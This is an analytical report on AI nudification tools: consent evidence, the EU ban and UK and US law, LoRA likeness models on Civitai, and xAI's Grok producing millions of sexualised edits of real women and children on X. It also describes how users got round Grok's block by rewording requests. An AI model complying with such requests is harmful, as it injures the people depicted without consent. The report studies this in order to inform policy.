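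The sales material suggests that people undressing themselves don't make up much of the business. The institute's analysts found sites that promised to undress "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends", and a TikTok video that suggested uploading a photo of "your crush". The offer to undress "any woman" doesn't depend on her permission, and an ex-girlfriend is unlikely to give it. The sites' examples mostly show women, while their marketing addresses men. If many customers were undressing themselves, one would expect more men in the pictures and more women among the intended buyers.

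The lack of consent checks is a better argument, because it suggests that the sites do not depend on consensual customers. Those customers could pass a check that compares the uploaded face with a live camera image, or that asks the person depicted to confirm. Some would dislike giving an anonymous operator that much information, but a business that depended on them would still have a reason to add a check, since it would help the business stay on good terms with payment firms and regulators. None of the bots that the institute analysed had any means of enforcing its consent rule.

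This evidence doesn't give a value for *p*, the benign share of users. But even under the generous assumptions applied to DeepNude, more than five in six users would have to be benign to justify release, and nothing in the requests, advertising or design of these sites suggests a share near that.

### The European Union's ban

The EU's ban on nudifiers began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include the ban, and the Council and the Parliament each added one in the following months, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement that the apps exist for "humiliating, degrading and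 objectifying" people, overwhelmingly women.

The legal text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that particular use. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant. For the company that puts a system on the market, the ban applies in two situations:

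1. The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
2. Such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, which people can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

Users break the ban only if they set out to make such material. The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abusive accounts. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A system meant for making nudes of real people must also be distributed in a way that lets the provider reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted.

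Applied to examples, this works out roughly as follows:

| System | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Site that undresses anyone in a photo, with a consent tick box | Banned |
| Site that makes nudes only of people who have provably agreed | Allowed |
| General image editor that produces fake nudes on request and has no working filter | Banned |
| The same editor with up-to-date filters, which its developer repairs when people get round them | Allowed |
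| Clothes try-on app that exposes no intimate parts | Outside the ban |
| Tool that draws cartoon nudes | Outside the ban |

The preamble excludes partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts, however degrading. The Commission may settle borderline cases differently, such as a picture that puts a real woman in a tiny bikini. It opened a consultation on draft guidelines on the day the ban began, which runs until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

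For a developer, the second situation matters most, because it makes preventing misuse a condition of release. The break-even rule depends on how many users are benign, but the EU's test doesn't consider this. An image editor with a thousand benign users for every abuser is still illegal if the abuser can reliably get fake nudes from it and the developer has no adequate filter. A tool that attracts mostly would-be abusers is legal if it reliably blocks their requests. Developers can also no longer release a tool first and add a filter after the press reports abuse. The word "reasonable" and the explicit exceptions for medical images and try-on apps leave some room for the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

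The article is harder to apply to downloadable models. What counts as an adequate correction depends partly on how the developer distributed the system, and the preamble mentions open-source releases, presumably because developers cannot repair copies on other people's computers. The article also sets no threshold for a "significant" technical modification. That matters for models like Alibaba's video model Wan, whose developers reported filtering unsuitable material from the training data. People adapted it anyway, and Cui and colleagues attributed two-thirds of the 4chan videos to it. The developer of such a model is in a much safer position if loading a ready-made add-on file counts as a significant modification.

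The fine for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €7 billion, which is a strong reason to test an image model before launch. The threat is weaker for the nudifiers themselves, because a regulator has to find an operator before it can fine one. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 80 percent of the 181 web addresses it studied had hidden registration records. One of the busiest sites had a company in England, another registration in Belize and terms of service under Estonian law.

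National authorities were also unsure of their roles. Some months before the ban began, one communications regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully settled how national authorities and the European AI Office would divide the work.

### The first test

On the morning the ban took effect, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most visited nudifiers were accessible from Germany and Italy. Together the ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their total. The sites' main effort to comply seemed to be pop-up warnings and boxes in which users confirm that they have consent.

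He also checked how ten sites handled an upload. He used a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist, because using a real woman's photo would have risked committing the abuse he was investigating. No site rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress the person without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free.

Strictly, none of these six results broke the ban, because an invented woman is not an identifiable person and cannot withhold consent. The sites probably process whatever people upload. A site could in theory have allowed the upload because it detected that the picture was artificial, but nothing suggests that any did. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need either full access to how nudifiers handle photos or legal protection for tests with real photos donated by volunteers. The test took place on the ban's first day. It shows that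 the prospect of fines had not persuaded most large operators to block European visitors in advance, but not how operators will respond to actual fines.

The sites still relied on services from companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and Meta was running an advertisement for the platform behind one of them. At least two sites sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's family of open-weight models.

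On the same day, the Commission demanded information from three of these suppliers, Apple, Google and Meta, about how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Benton (2026), *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*. The EU's Digital Services Act gives the Commission power over large platforms and search engines but not over a nudifier with its own website, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*. The new ban therefore covers the tool itself, while the older act covers some of the places where people find it.

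### British and American law

The United Kingdom has relied more on criminal law. Since February 6, 2026, it has been an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one, which would cover both sides of exchanges like those on 4chan. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026, also makes it a crime to supply nudification tools and gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a report. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue considers app stores the main gap because the regulator, Ofcom, has limited powers over them.

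American federal law is narrower. The Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't ban the tools. Some states and cities have gone after the services themselves. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in August 2024. Under California's AB 621, signed in October 2025, a company that keeps providing services to a deepfake pornography site for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does can be liable along with the site's operator.

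## Open image models and add-ons that copy a real person

Most nudifiers run on general-purpose image models that their operators did not build. The models' developers released them for free, and people also use them for advertising, animation and teaching. The best known is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022. A small add-on file can make it generate images of a particular person, and the people who want that file are a different group from those who want the model.

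### What the extra file does

An image model like Stable Diffusion learns from a huge collection of captioned pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with random noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's prompt, until an image is left. Stability AI published the model's weights, so anyone with a good graphics card can run it at home.

The model alone draws a convincing woman, but seldom a convincing likeness of a given woman unless her picture appeared often in the training data. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, fills that gap. A model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, and retraining them all takes a lot of computing power. LoRA leaves each table *W* as it is and adds a small correction:

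W′ = W + U·V

*U* and *V* are long, thin tables. If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers. If *U* is 1,000 by 8 and *V* is 8 by 1,000, together they hold 16,000 numbers, or 1.6 percent as many, and training changes only those. The resulting file can't generate images by itself. When it is loaded with the model, it makes the model's images more like whatever the training photos had in common.

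The same method can make an add-on file that copies a potter's glaze from photos of the bowls or a woman's face and figure from photos of her, so a developer has no obvious way to allow the first use and prevent the second. Making a file also takes little effort. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that many makers of likeness files had used as few as 20 photos, and that one video tutorial promised a finished file in 15 minutes.

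Users can load several add-ons at once, and Civitai is the main site for sharing them. Well before Civitai changed its rules, 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* reported that people were combining the site's models of real individuals with its pornographic models. Civitai banned the resulting images but hosted both kinds of model.

### Stability AI's release and its second thoughts

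Stability opened Stable Diffusion to researchers on August 10, 2022 and to everyone on August 22, according to TokenizedHQ's *Are you looking for a timeline of all Stable Diffusion release dates?* Just over a thousand researchers had the code in between, as ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* reported at the time. (The leak that Bernardi and colleagues place 12 days after the first release therefore came at about the moment when Stability published the weights itself, which makes it a weaker example of a failed gate than it first appears.)

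The research stage lasted only twelve days. Researchers could find technical faults, but they could not show what the public would do with the model. Stability also had a warning from TechCrunch, quoted by ETCentric, that fake images of public figures, even unconvincing ones, open "a large can of worms".

That November Stability tried to make the model itself safer by using a classifier to remove sexual pictures from the training data for version 2.0. Many users complained angrily that the new version drew bodies badly and no longer imitated celebrities or living artists well. The classifier had also removed many harmless pictures of people, and in December Stability released version 2.1 with a looser filter.

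Users could reject both versions and keep using the old ones. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) lists the 30 most downloaded add-ons on Civitai in January 2025. At least 22 were for version 1.5, which came out before the filter. One of the 30 openly advertised nudification and had about 363,000 downloads.

Wagner and Cetinic also explain why cleaner training data would have achieved little even if everyone had upgraded. People copy someone's likeness with add-ons, and add-on makers supply their own pictures, so they can put back whatever the developer took out. The filter may still have deterred people who only typed prompts into the plain model.

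In 2025 Stability turned to its terms of use instead, banning sexually explicit use of its models from July 31. Civitai acknowledged its users' frustration but withdrew Stability's core models from its own image generator on July 30 (*Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025). The new terms bound an identifiable company like Civitai, but Stability had no means of enforcing them against people with copies of the models at home.

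### Counting the likeness models

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted models that copy real people in two ways. First they listed every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", after an initial check showed that such models were almost always meant to produce photorealistic pictures of real people. Then they searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger general-purpose site, for models whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open model from Black Forest Labs. They dropped the rarely used ones and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 to decide which copied a real person. They generated no images, for ethical reasons.

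The first count gave 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024, or about 430 each. About 2,800 people had uploaded them. Half of these people had shared only one model, and one had shared 975. Few can have been motivated by the tips, which totaled about $1,500, or four cents a model. More than 1,000 models of supposed celebrities carried an Instagram tag, and at least one of the people copied had fewer than 10,000 followers.

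The second count shows how the two model families differ:

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Models that copy a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Their share of downloads on Civitai | 8.5% | 21% |
| Share of them depicting women | 95% | 97% |

Flux appeared in August 2024, and uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in the same month. By December, 44 percent of new Flux add-ons there copied a real person. The timing suggests that Flux's marginal harm, *m*, was more than negligible, since the better model seems to have drawn in people whom Stable Diffusion had not satisfied. This weakens the argument Black Forest Labs could have made, that *m* was close to zero because Stable Diffusion already let people do all this. Uploads were already rising before August, though, so Flux cannot account for all of the growth.

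The makers' intent is harder to establish than the number of files. Hawkins and colleagues found the tag "sexy" on 14.5 percent of the celebrity models and "nude" or "nsfw" on well under 1 percent. Some model descriptions were more direct, and one maker explained that the training photos had been explicit. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women and 14 depicted adult performers.

The 14.5 percent is a poor measure of the abusive share, because it could mislead in either direction.

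The "sexy" tag does not reliably show what a likeness file was made for. An admirer may add it to a harmless file, and a maker who planned sexual pictures had reason to leave it off, since Civitai banned such pictures of real people. Wagner and Cetinic found the tag on 21 percent of all models tagged "woman", most of which do not copy a particular person. Likeness files carried it less often than the site's other models of women, which suggests that their makers had tamer purposes or were more discreet.

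How people later used the files is better evidence, though still partial. Cui and colleagues studied fake nudes on 4chan in early 2026 and collected links to 1,451 openly sexual models. Of these, 864 were add-ons for copying a particular person, and 98.6 percent of those depicted women. This shows that abusers use such add-ons heavily. The study doesn't cover fans who downloaded one, made a portrait and never used 4chan, so the benign share *p* remains unknown.

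### Civitai's ban

Until 2025, Civitai's rules did not prohibit a model of a real person if its sample pictures were decent, although they did prohibit showing real people "in any mature or suggestive context". Hugging Face's written policy was stricter and barred content published without the consent of the people it represents, but Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models of real people there.

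In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai stopped creators from earning money on real-person content and made it harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. This did not satisfy Civitai's card processor, which decided to stop handling its payments on May 23, LA Weekly reported. On May 22, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people, famous or not, even if the content was innocent. Civitai called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners".

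Civitai was under other pressure too. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media had been covering the site's role in abuse for some time, and Hawkins and colleagues' study had come out about two weeks earlier. A note added to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) welcomed the decision. But critics had described the problem for years, and Civitai acted the week it was about to lose card payments.

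### What followed

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to Wagner and Cetinic's data. A journalist used the data for 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* and found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face under names that hid their purpose. Volunteers had started saving files earlier in May, when Civitai first hinted at changes. Civitai then gave uploaders a short grace period, which helped the volunteers.

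One in ten is a minimum, because copies also went elsewhere. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight model-sharing sites up to May 2026 for models advertised for a harmful purpose, and found 997 that Civitai had removed but that were still downloadable through an archive. Cui and colleagues found that hosts had at least once deleted 63 percent of the sexual models shared on 4chan, and that all of the deleted models were still available.

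Neither figure is the survival rate of banned models, because Wang and colleagues counted harmful models of every kind, from gore to copyright infringement, and Cui and colleagues started from working links, so they missed models that had vanished. Wang and colleagues found 935 likeness models across the eight sites, while Hawkins and colleagues found more than 34,000 on Civitai alone before the ban. These two counts can't show how much the number fell, because Wang and colleagues searched by a short list of keywords and Hawkins and colleagues used a tag.

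There is weak evidence of displacement. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments in a 4chan community from June 9 to November 21, 2025. Mentions of models, add-ons and similar resources rose briefly in July and August, which the paper interprets as a possible effect of Civitai's ban. But the data begin after the ban, so there is no earlier level to compare with, and other policies also changed that summer. Stability changed its terms at the end of July, and a rival host restricted pornographic and celebrity models that month, as 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

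Medeiros and colleagues also identified 156 add-ons for 141 female celebrities in those five and a half months, or about 28 a month. Users had uploaded almost 2,400 celebrity models to Civitai in December 2024 alone. This suggests that the makers did not simply move to the forum, though they had other places to go.

This flow of new files matters more than the survival of old ones. Archives can preserve a model of an actress who was famous in 2024, but to copy a woman nobody had copied by May 2025, someone has to make a new model and find a place to share it. Nobody seems to have measured how many likeness models people have uploaded across all sites since the ban, which would be the best evidence of whether it worked.

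The ban also came late because abusers no longer need a likeness file for many of their pictures. Current tools can undress a person or animate a sexual video from one photo. Consistent with this, Cui and colleagues attributed 36 percent of the wholly synthetic celebrity images to SDXL, the Stable Diffusion version with the most shared likeness add-ons, but only 18 percent of the images of other people. A ban on likeness files mainly protects women with many public photos and does little for an abuser's classmate.

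### Banning one feature or restricting the whole model

Supporters saw the lack of control as the purpose of open release. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, spoke of "democratizing image generation". Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, thought the crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL-E was that Stability had "released the whole thing", so people could run it on their own computers and use it commercially. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever* stressed that anyone could build on the model for free, and listed tools people had made within days, including a plug-in for designers.

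On this view, a company can take back a model that people use only through its website. The events of 2025 support this. Payment firms and a change in Stability's terms made it harder to produce lawful adult pictures of invented people on the main sites, but people who ran the model at home didn't need anyone's permission. Restricting the whole model would also have mostly hurt people who copy no one, since only 15 percent of the 221,304 add-ons that Wagner and Cetinic examined were made to copy a real person.

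Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio, the share of abuse stopped divided by the share of honest use stopped, allows a rough comparison between banning likeness models and restricting the base model. In Hawkins and colleagues' sample, likeness models made up about 12 of every 100 downloads on Civitai. Suppose half of those 12 serve abuse and none of the other 88 do. Banning likeness models then stops all 6 abusive downloads and 6 of the 94 honest ones, for a ratio of about 16. Restricting the base model stops all 100 downloads, for a ratio of 1.

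The ban's advantage shrinks under assumptions less favorable to it. If 60 percent of the abusers find a copy elsewhere and the honest users give up, the ban scores about 6 and the whole-model restriction 0.4. If abusers also make 12 of the other 88 downloads, for example of add-ons that undress whoever is in a photo, the ban scores about 2. It still beats restricting the whole model, but it now misses most of the abuse.

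Different parties also control the two measures. Once Stability had published the weights, only the sites that host add-ons could ban a feature, and each could ban it only on its own site. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an earlier case in which many members of Reddit's deepfake forum moved to MrDeepFakes, a site devoted to such material, after Reddit closed the forum in 2018. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse likeness add-ons for everyone, but it gives up the openness that Willison praised.

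Civitai's ban could have been narrower. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts require evidence of consent before they accept a model of a real person. This would be a small burden on honest users, because a woman who wants pictures of herself can make a model from her own photos without publishing it. The rule would do more harm to satire. Two of the deleted models that turned up on Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, who is unlikely to consent. A host could exempt politicians, but they are also targets of sexual deepfakes. In 2024, as Ding and colleagues recount, the American Sunlight Project found tens of thousands of these deepfakes depicting 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women.

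## Grok's image editing on X

Unlike Stability AI, which lost control of Stable Diffusion once people had their own copies, Elon Musk's AI company xAI kept control of its chatbot, Grok. The image tool ran on xAI's servers and posted its results on X, the social network Musk also controls, so xAI could see each request and change the rules at any time. Between December 29, 2025 and January 14, 2026, xAI opened photo editing to everyone on X, restricted it to paying users, and then blocked revealing edits of real people. Several groups counted images during this period, so there is better data on this episode than on any nudifier.

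### From launch to block

Grok has been available in X's public threads since December 2024. Users tag its account under a post, and it replies in the same thread. Most people use it to look things up, check claims or argue, according to earlier research cited in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026).

The Independent dates the new editing feature, which let users have Grok alter a real photo by describing the change in a few words, to December 29. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Users then flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and children in photos, put them in bikinis or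 change their poses.

Someone who wanted to harass a woman with a fake nude used to need a tool, a photo of her, a private place to make the picture and a public place to post it. Fontana and colleagues point out that Grok combined these in one step. The photo was often already on X, and Grok published the fake in a reply. Use and initial harm, two stages of the misuse chain, therefore happened together, so nobody could intervene between them.

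On January 8 or 9 (reports differ), X limited image generation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On January 14 it announced that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The block did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

xAI had good reason to expect the abuse. Nudifiers were already drawing tens of millions of visits a month, and the company had courted people who wanted fewer limits. It had promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that other AI systems reject, and it marketed a "spicy mode". Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, makes both points in a lawsuit that Rankin (2026) describes in the Associated Press report *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Jones also argues that most major developers prevent their products from making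 sexual images at all, and that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent". No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service, but none of the three annual reports X has filed mentions Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

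xAI also opened editing to everybody at once, so its first real trial was the launch. A trial with a few thousand users would have shown some of the demand within days. It probably would not have predicted the craze, which grew because people could see one another's pictures.

### How many images, and how many were sexual

Conger and colleagues used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's pictures and more than 4.4 million between December 31 and January 8, about 14 times as many. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from January 1 to 7. One model picked out images of women and the other judged whether the images were sexual, and journalists checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexual.

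The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65 percent) as sexualised, according to the group's table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about three million of all the images would be sexualised. Musk unsuccessfully sued the group in 2023, and an appeal is pending.

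Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed 24 hours of the Grok account's images in early January and classed about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or nudifying. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune*'s *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that these made up 85 percent of what the account posted. AI Forensics, a European research group, sampled 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1 and found that about half showed people in minimal attire. It repeated the measurement on January 13 and 14 and published both results in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

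| Measurement | Period | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | About 50% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Men, women or children in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | Sexual images of women | At least 41% |
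| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |
| AI Forensics | January 13 to 14 | People in minimal attire | Under 10% |

Most of the gap between 41 and 65 percent arises because the Times counted only images of women, while the campaign group counted images of anyone. The Independent reports that almost two million of the group's three million images showed women, about 43 percent of everything Grok posted and close to the Times figure. Many of the others presumably showed men, and some of those were probably jokes like Musk's picture of himself. The group also counted anyone in swimwear, so it would include an ordinary beach photo, whereas the Times used a model to judge which images were sexual.

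Oh's 85 percent is harder to reconcile with the rest. Her hourly figure implies a total of about 7,900 images an hour, while the Times count averages more than 20,000. She may have picked a quiet day, but more likely her collection missed much of the account's output. If so, her share could be too high or too low, depending on what it missed.

Oh also found that the five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes together averaged 79 new undressing images an hour, or one for every 85 of Grok's. This doesn't show that Grok made more fake nudes than the nudification industry, because nudifiers deliver their pictures privately, so a count of images posted on websites misses most of what they make, and many of Grok's images were less explicit than a nude.

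### The estimate for children

The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Each sampled image represents 231 of the roughly 4.62 million on X, which gives an estimate of about 23,000. The standard error of a count like this is roughly its square root, here 10, so a 95 percent interval runs from about 81 to 121 images in the sample, or 19,000 to 28,000 on X. The margin for the 65 percent, calculated the same way, is less than one percentage point.

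Classification errors could matter more, because the category is rare. If the analysis mistook a young-looking adult for a child in one of every 500 other sexualised images, 26 of the 101 would be errors, and the estimate would fall to about 17,000. The analysis could also have missed children who looked older.

Vergnolle writes that Grok made "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images. This overstates the group's finding, because 23,000 is the middle of its range and its definition includes images of a child in a swimsuit, which are not always illegal. Musk said he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, according to The Media Leader. Both his statement and the group's estimate could be right, because an image could count as sexualised without nudity. Neither figure measures how many images broke the law.

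### What the counts leave out

All these figures describe images that Grok's account posted in public. They exclude everything people made in the app or on the website, where the tool allowed more explicit material.

The 41 and 65 percent figures also don't directly measure consent. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini counts as sexualised under some of the definitions, although he chose to share it. A picture made for a model who asked Grok to change her own outfit would count too, and a picture of an invented person might. Many women plainly had not agreed. Conger and colleagues quote one who told Grok on January 5 to delete a sexualised picture of her at once. But calculating the abusive share from either figure would require knowing who asked for each picture and whose photo it was.

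### The paywall and the block

A paywall reduces the number of sexualised images mainly by reducing how many images Grok makes, while a content block mainly reduces the share that are sexual. Conger and colleagues write that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images but give no figure. AI Forensics measured only the share, which fell from about half to under 10 percent. If the total number of images had also halved, the number showing people in minimal attire would have fallen by at least nine-tenths.

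Much of the fall in the share must have come before the block, because X announced the block on January 14 and AI Forensics took its second sample on January 13 and 14. The paywall could have caused the fall if sexual requests were much less common among subscribers, but their share would have had to be under 10 percent when the overall share was about 50. Users had targeted Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, and she told *Fortune* that many of the accounts involved already had the verification that comes with a subscription. Her account is only one person's experience, but it counts against the paywall explanation.

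X more likely began filtering requests before it announced the block. AI Forensics also interprets the fall as a sign that X had introduced safeguards. Publicity may also have contributed, since several governments had opened investigations by then and some users may have lost interest or become afraid. Without daily figures for paying and non-paying users, nobody outside the company can separate these causes.

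The block's own effect is clearer from the kinds of pictures Grok made. Conger and colleagues report that in the week after the block, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in other close-fitting clothes.

Critics objected to the paywall on principle. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said it turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service", and Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that it made them "profitable". DeepNude had also charged for its more usable fakes. A subscription does leave a name and a payment card on file, which could deter abusers or help the police find them. But Henry Ajder, who led the study of the Telegram bot, told *Fortune* that users can give false details and pay by temporary means, and that the check works only after the harm is done.

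A paywall also restricts honest users. If subscribers and non-subscribers misuse the tool at the same rate, the paywall's Targetedness Ratio is 1, no better than withholding the tool. Blocking one kind of edit doesn't affect someone who wants a picture of a dragon, but it does restrict satirists and people who want a revealing picture of themselves.

### Five weeks after the block

Fontana and colleagues measured what remained. X had refused their request for data under the Digital Services Act, so they used ten of their own accounts to open the page of Grok's replies at random times from February 19 to March 27, 2026. They saved about two million conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image by Grok, and could still retrieve the images in 50,041 of those.

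An AI model that reads both text and images flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. One researcher checked them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the conversations with images. The share exceeded 4 percent on several days and 6 percent once. The researchers couldn't examine 1,436 conversations, which may be disproportionately abusive because X or the users might have deleted the pictures. If all of them were abusive, the rate would be 5.8 percent.

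The drop from 65 percent to 3 percent doesn't measure the effect of the restrictions. The campaign group counted every image with a person in revealing clothing, including harmless ones, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. Fontana's team also collected no data from before the paywall, and says it cannot tell whether the abuse rose or fell.

Their breakdown shows which kinds of requests got past the block. Only 5.2 percent of the confirmed cases involved a change into swimwear, the edit that X had named in its announcement. In 60 percent the user asked for more revealing clothing of some kind, and in 42 percent for the removal of clothes or more nudity. (A conversation can fall into several categories.) X seems to have been better at detecting bikinis than at detecting the purpose of a request. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the photo,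 the request and the result together before Grok posts anything, because the same edit can be innocent for one photo and abusive for another.

About 81 percent of the people in the pictures appeared to be women. The researchers' model labelled 23 percent as private individuals, but in a test it chose the right public role only 52 percent of the time, so the 23 percent figure is very uncertain.

### Grok's user mix

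Fontana and colleagues also counted users, which no study of a nudifier has managed. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2 percent of those who had asked Grok for images. A group of 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56 percent of the cases. The nine most active accounted for 20 percent, or about 34 cases each, in public over five weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it takes action against such accounts, unless X was slow to find them.

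If 4.2 percent of users were abusers, about 96 percent would be benign, which is almost exactly the break-even share in the first section's worked example. But 4.2 percent is probably too low. The researchers saw only two or three image conversations per user, so someone who abused Grok once in twenty requests would often pass as benign. The figure also covers only the period after both restrictions and excludes the app.

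The marginal fraction, *m*, is uncertain too. Anyone Grok refused could have used one of the many nudifiers. But the fourteenfold rise in images suggests that most participants had not been looking for another tool, and nudifiers don't post the images in a thread with the victim's name in it. A low *m* is therefore more plausible for the making of the pictures than for the public humiliation.

X could have removed revealing edits of real people and kept the rest of Grok, so the relevant user mix is that of this one function. In 57 of the 1,526 cases, or 3.7 percent, the requesters wrote as if they were the person in the picture. This is the closest thing to a measurement of consensual use in any of the cases so far. It is rough, because someone can pretend to be the woman in a photo, a husband may have his wife's permission, and the researchers' screening looked for abuse and may have missed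 some people editing themselves. Still, the break-even share was 33 percent in the most lenient case in the earlier table, which assumed little harm per abuser and 90 percent of that harm unavoidable. Even if the researchers had missed five out of six consensual requests, the consensual share would be below that.

### The app and the website

AI Forensics, working with the magazine *Wired*, found that Grok's website and app could make much more explicit images than its account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On January 19, five days after the block, AI Forensics was still finding pictures and videos made with Grok Imagine that showed people who might be minors. It reported them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that flags illegal content.

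In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and of one elected American politician, on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI removed the links *Wired* had found. A restriction on X alone was bound to leave this gap. It stopped some of the publishing, which had made Grok worse than a nudifier, but anyone willing to switch to another of the company's products could still use Grok as a private nudifier.

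Some people may have chosen Grok for that reason. In a proposed class action that added plaintiffs in July, a minor alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from one photo of her, and that he picked it because it was less restrictive, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026). If the allegation is true, one user made nearly a third as many images as the campaign group estimated for all sexualised images of children on X during those 11 days, and a count of public posts would not have revealed that he was making them.

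### Investigations and lawsuits

The company says users are responsible for what they make. Musk said that anyone who makes illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it, and X says it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company and been renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. In November it told the Associated Press that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool, that it had promptly tightened protections, and that it reports offenders to the police. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026).

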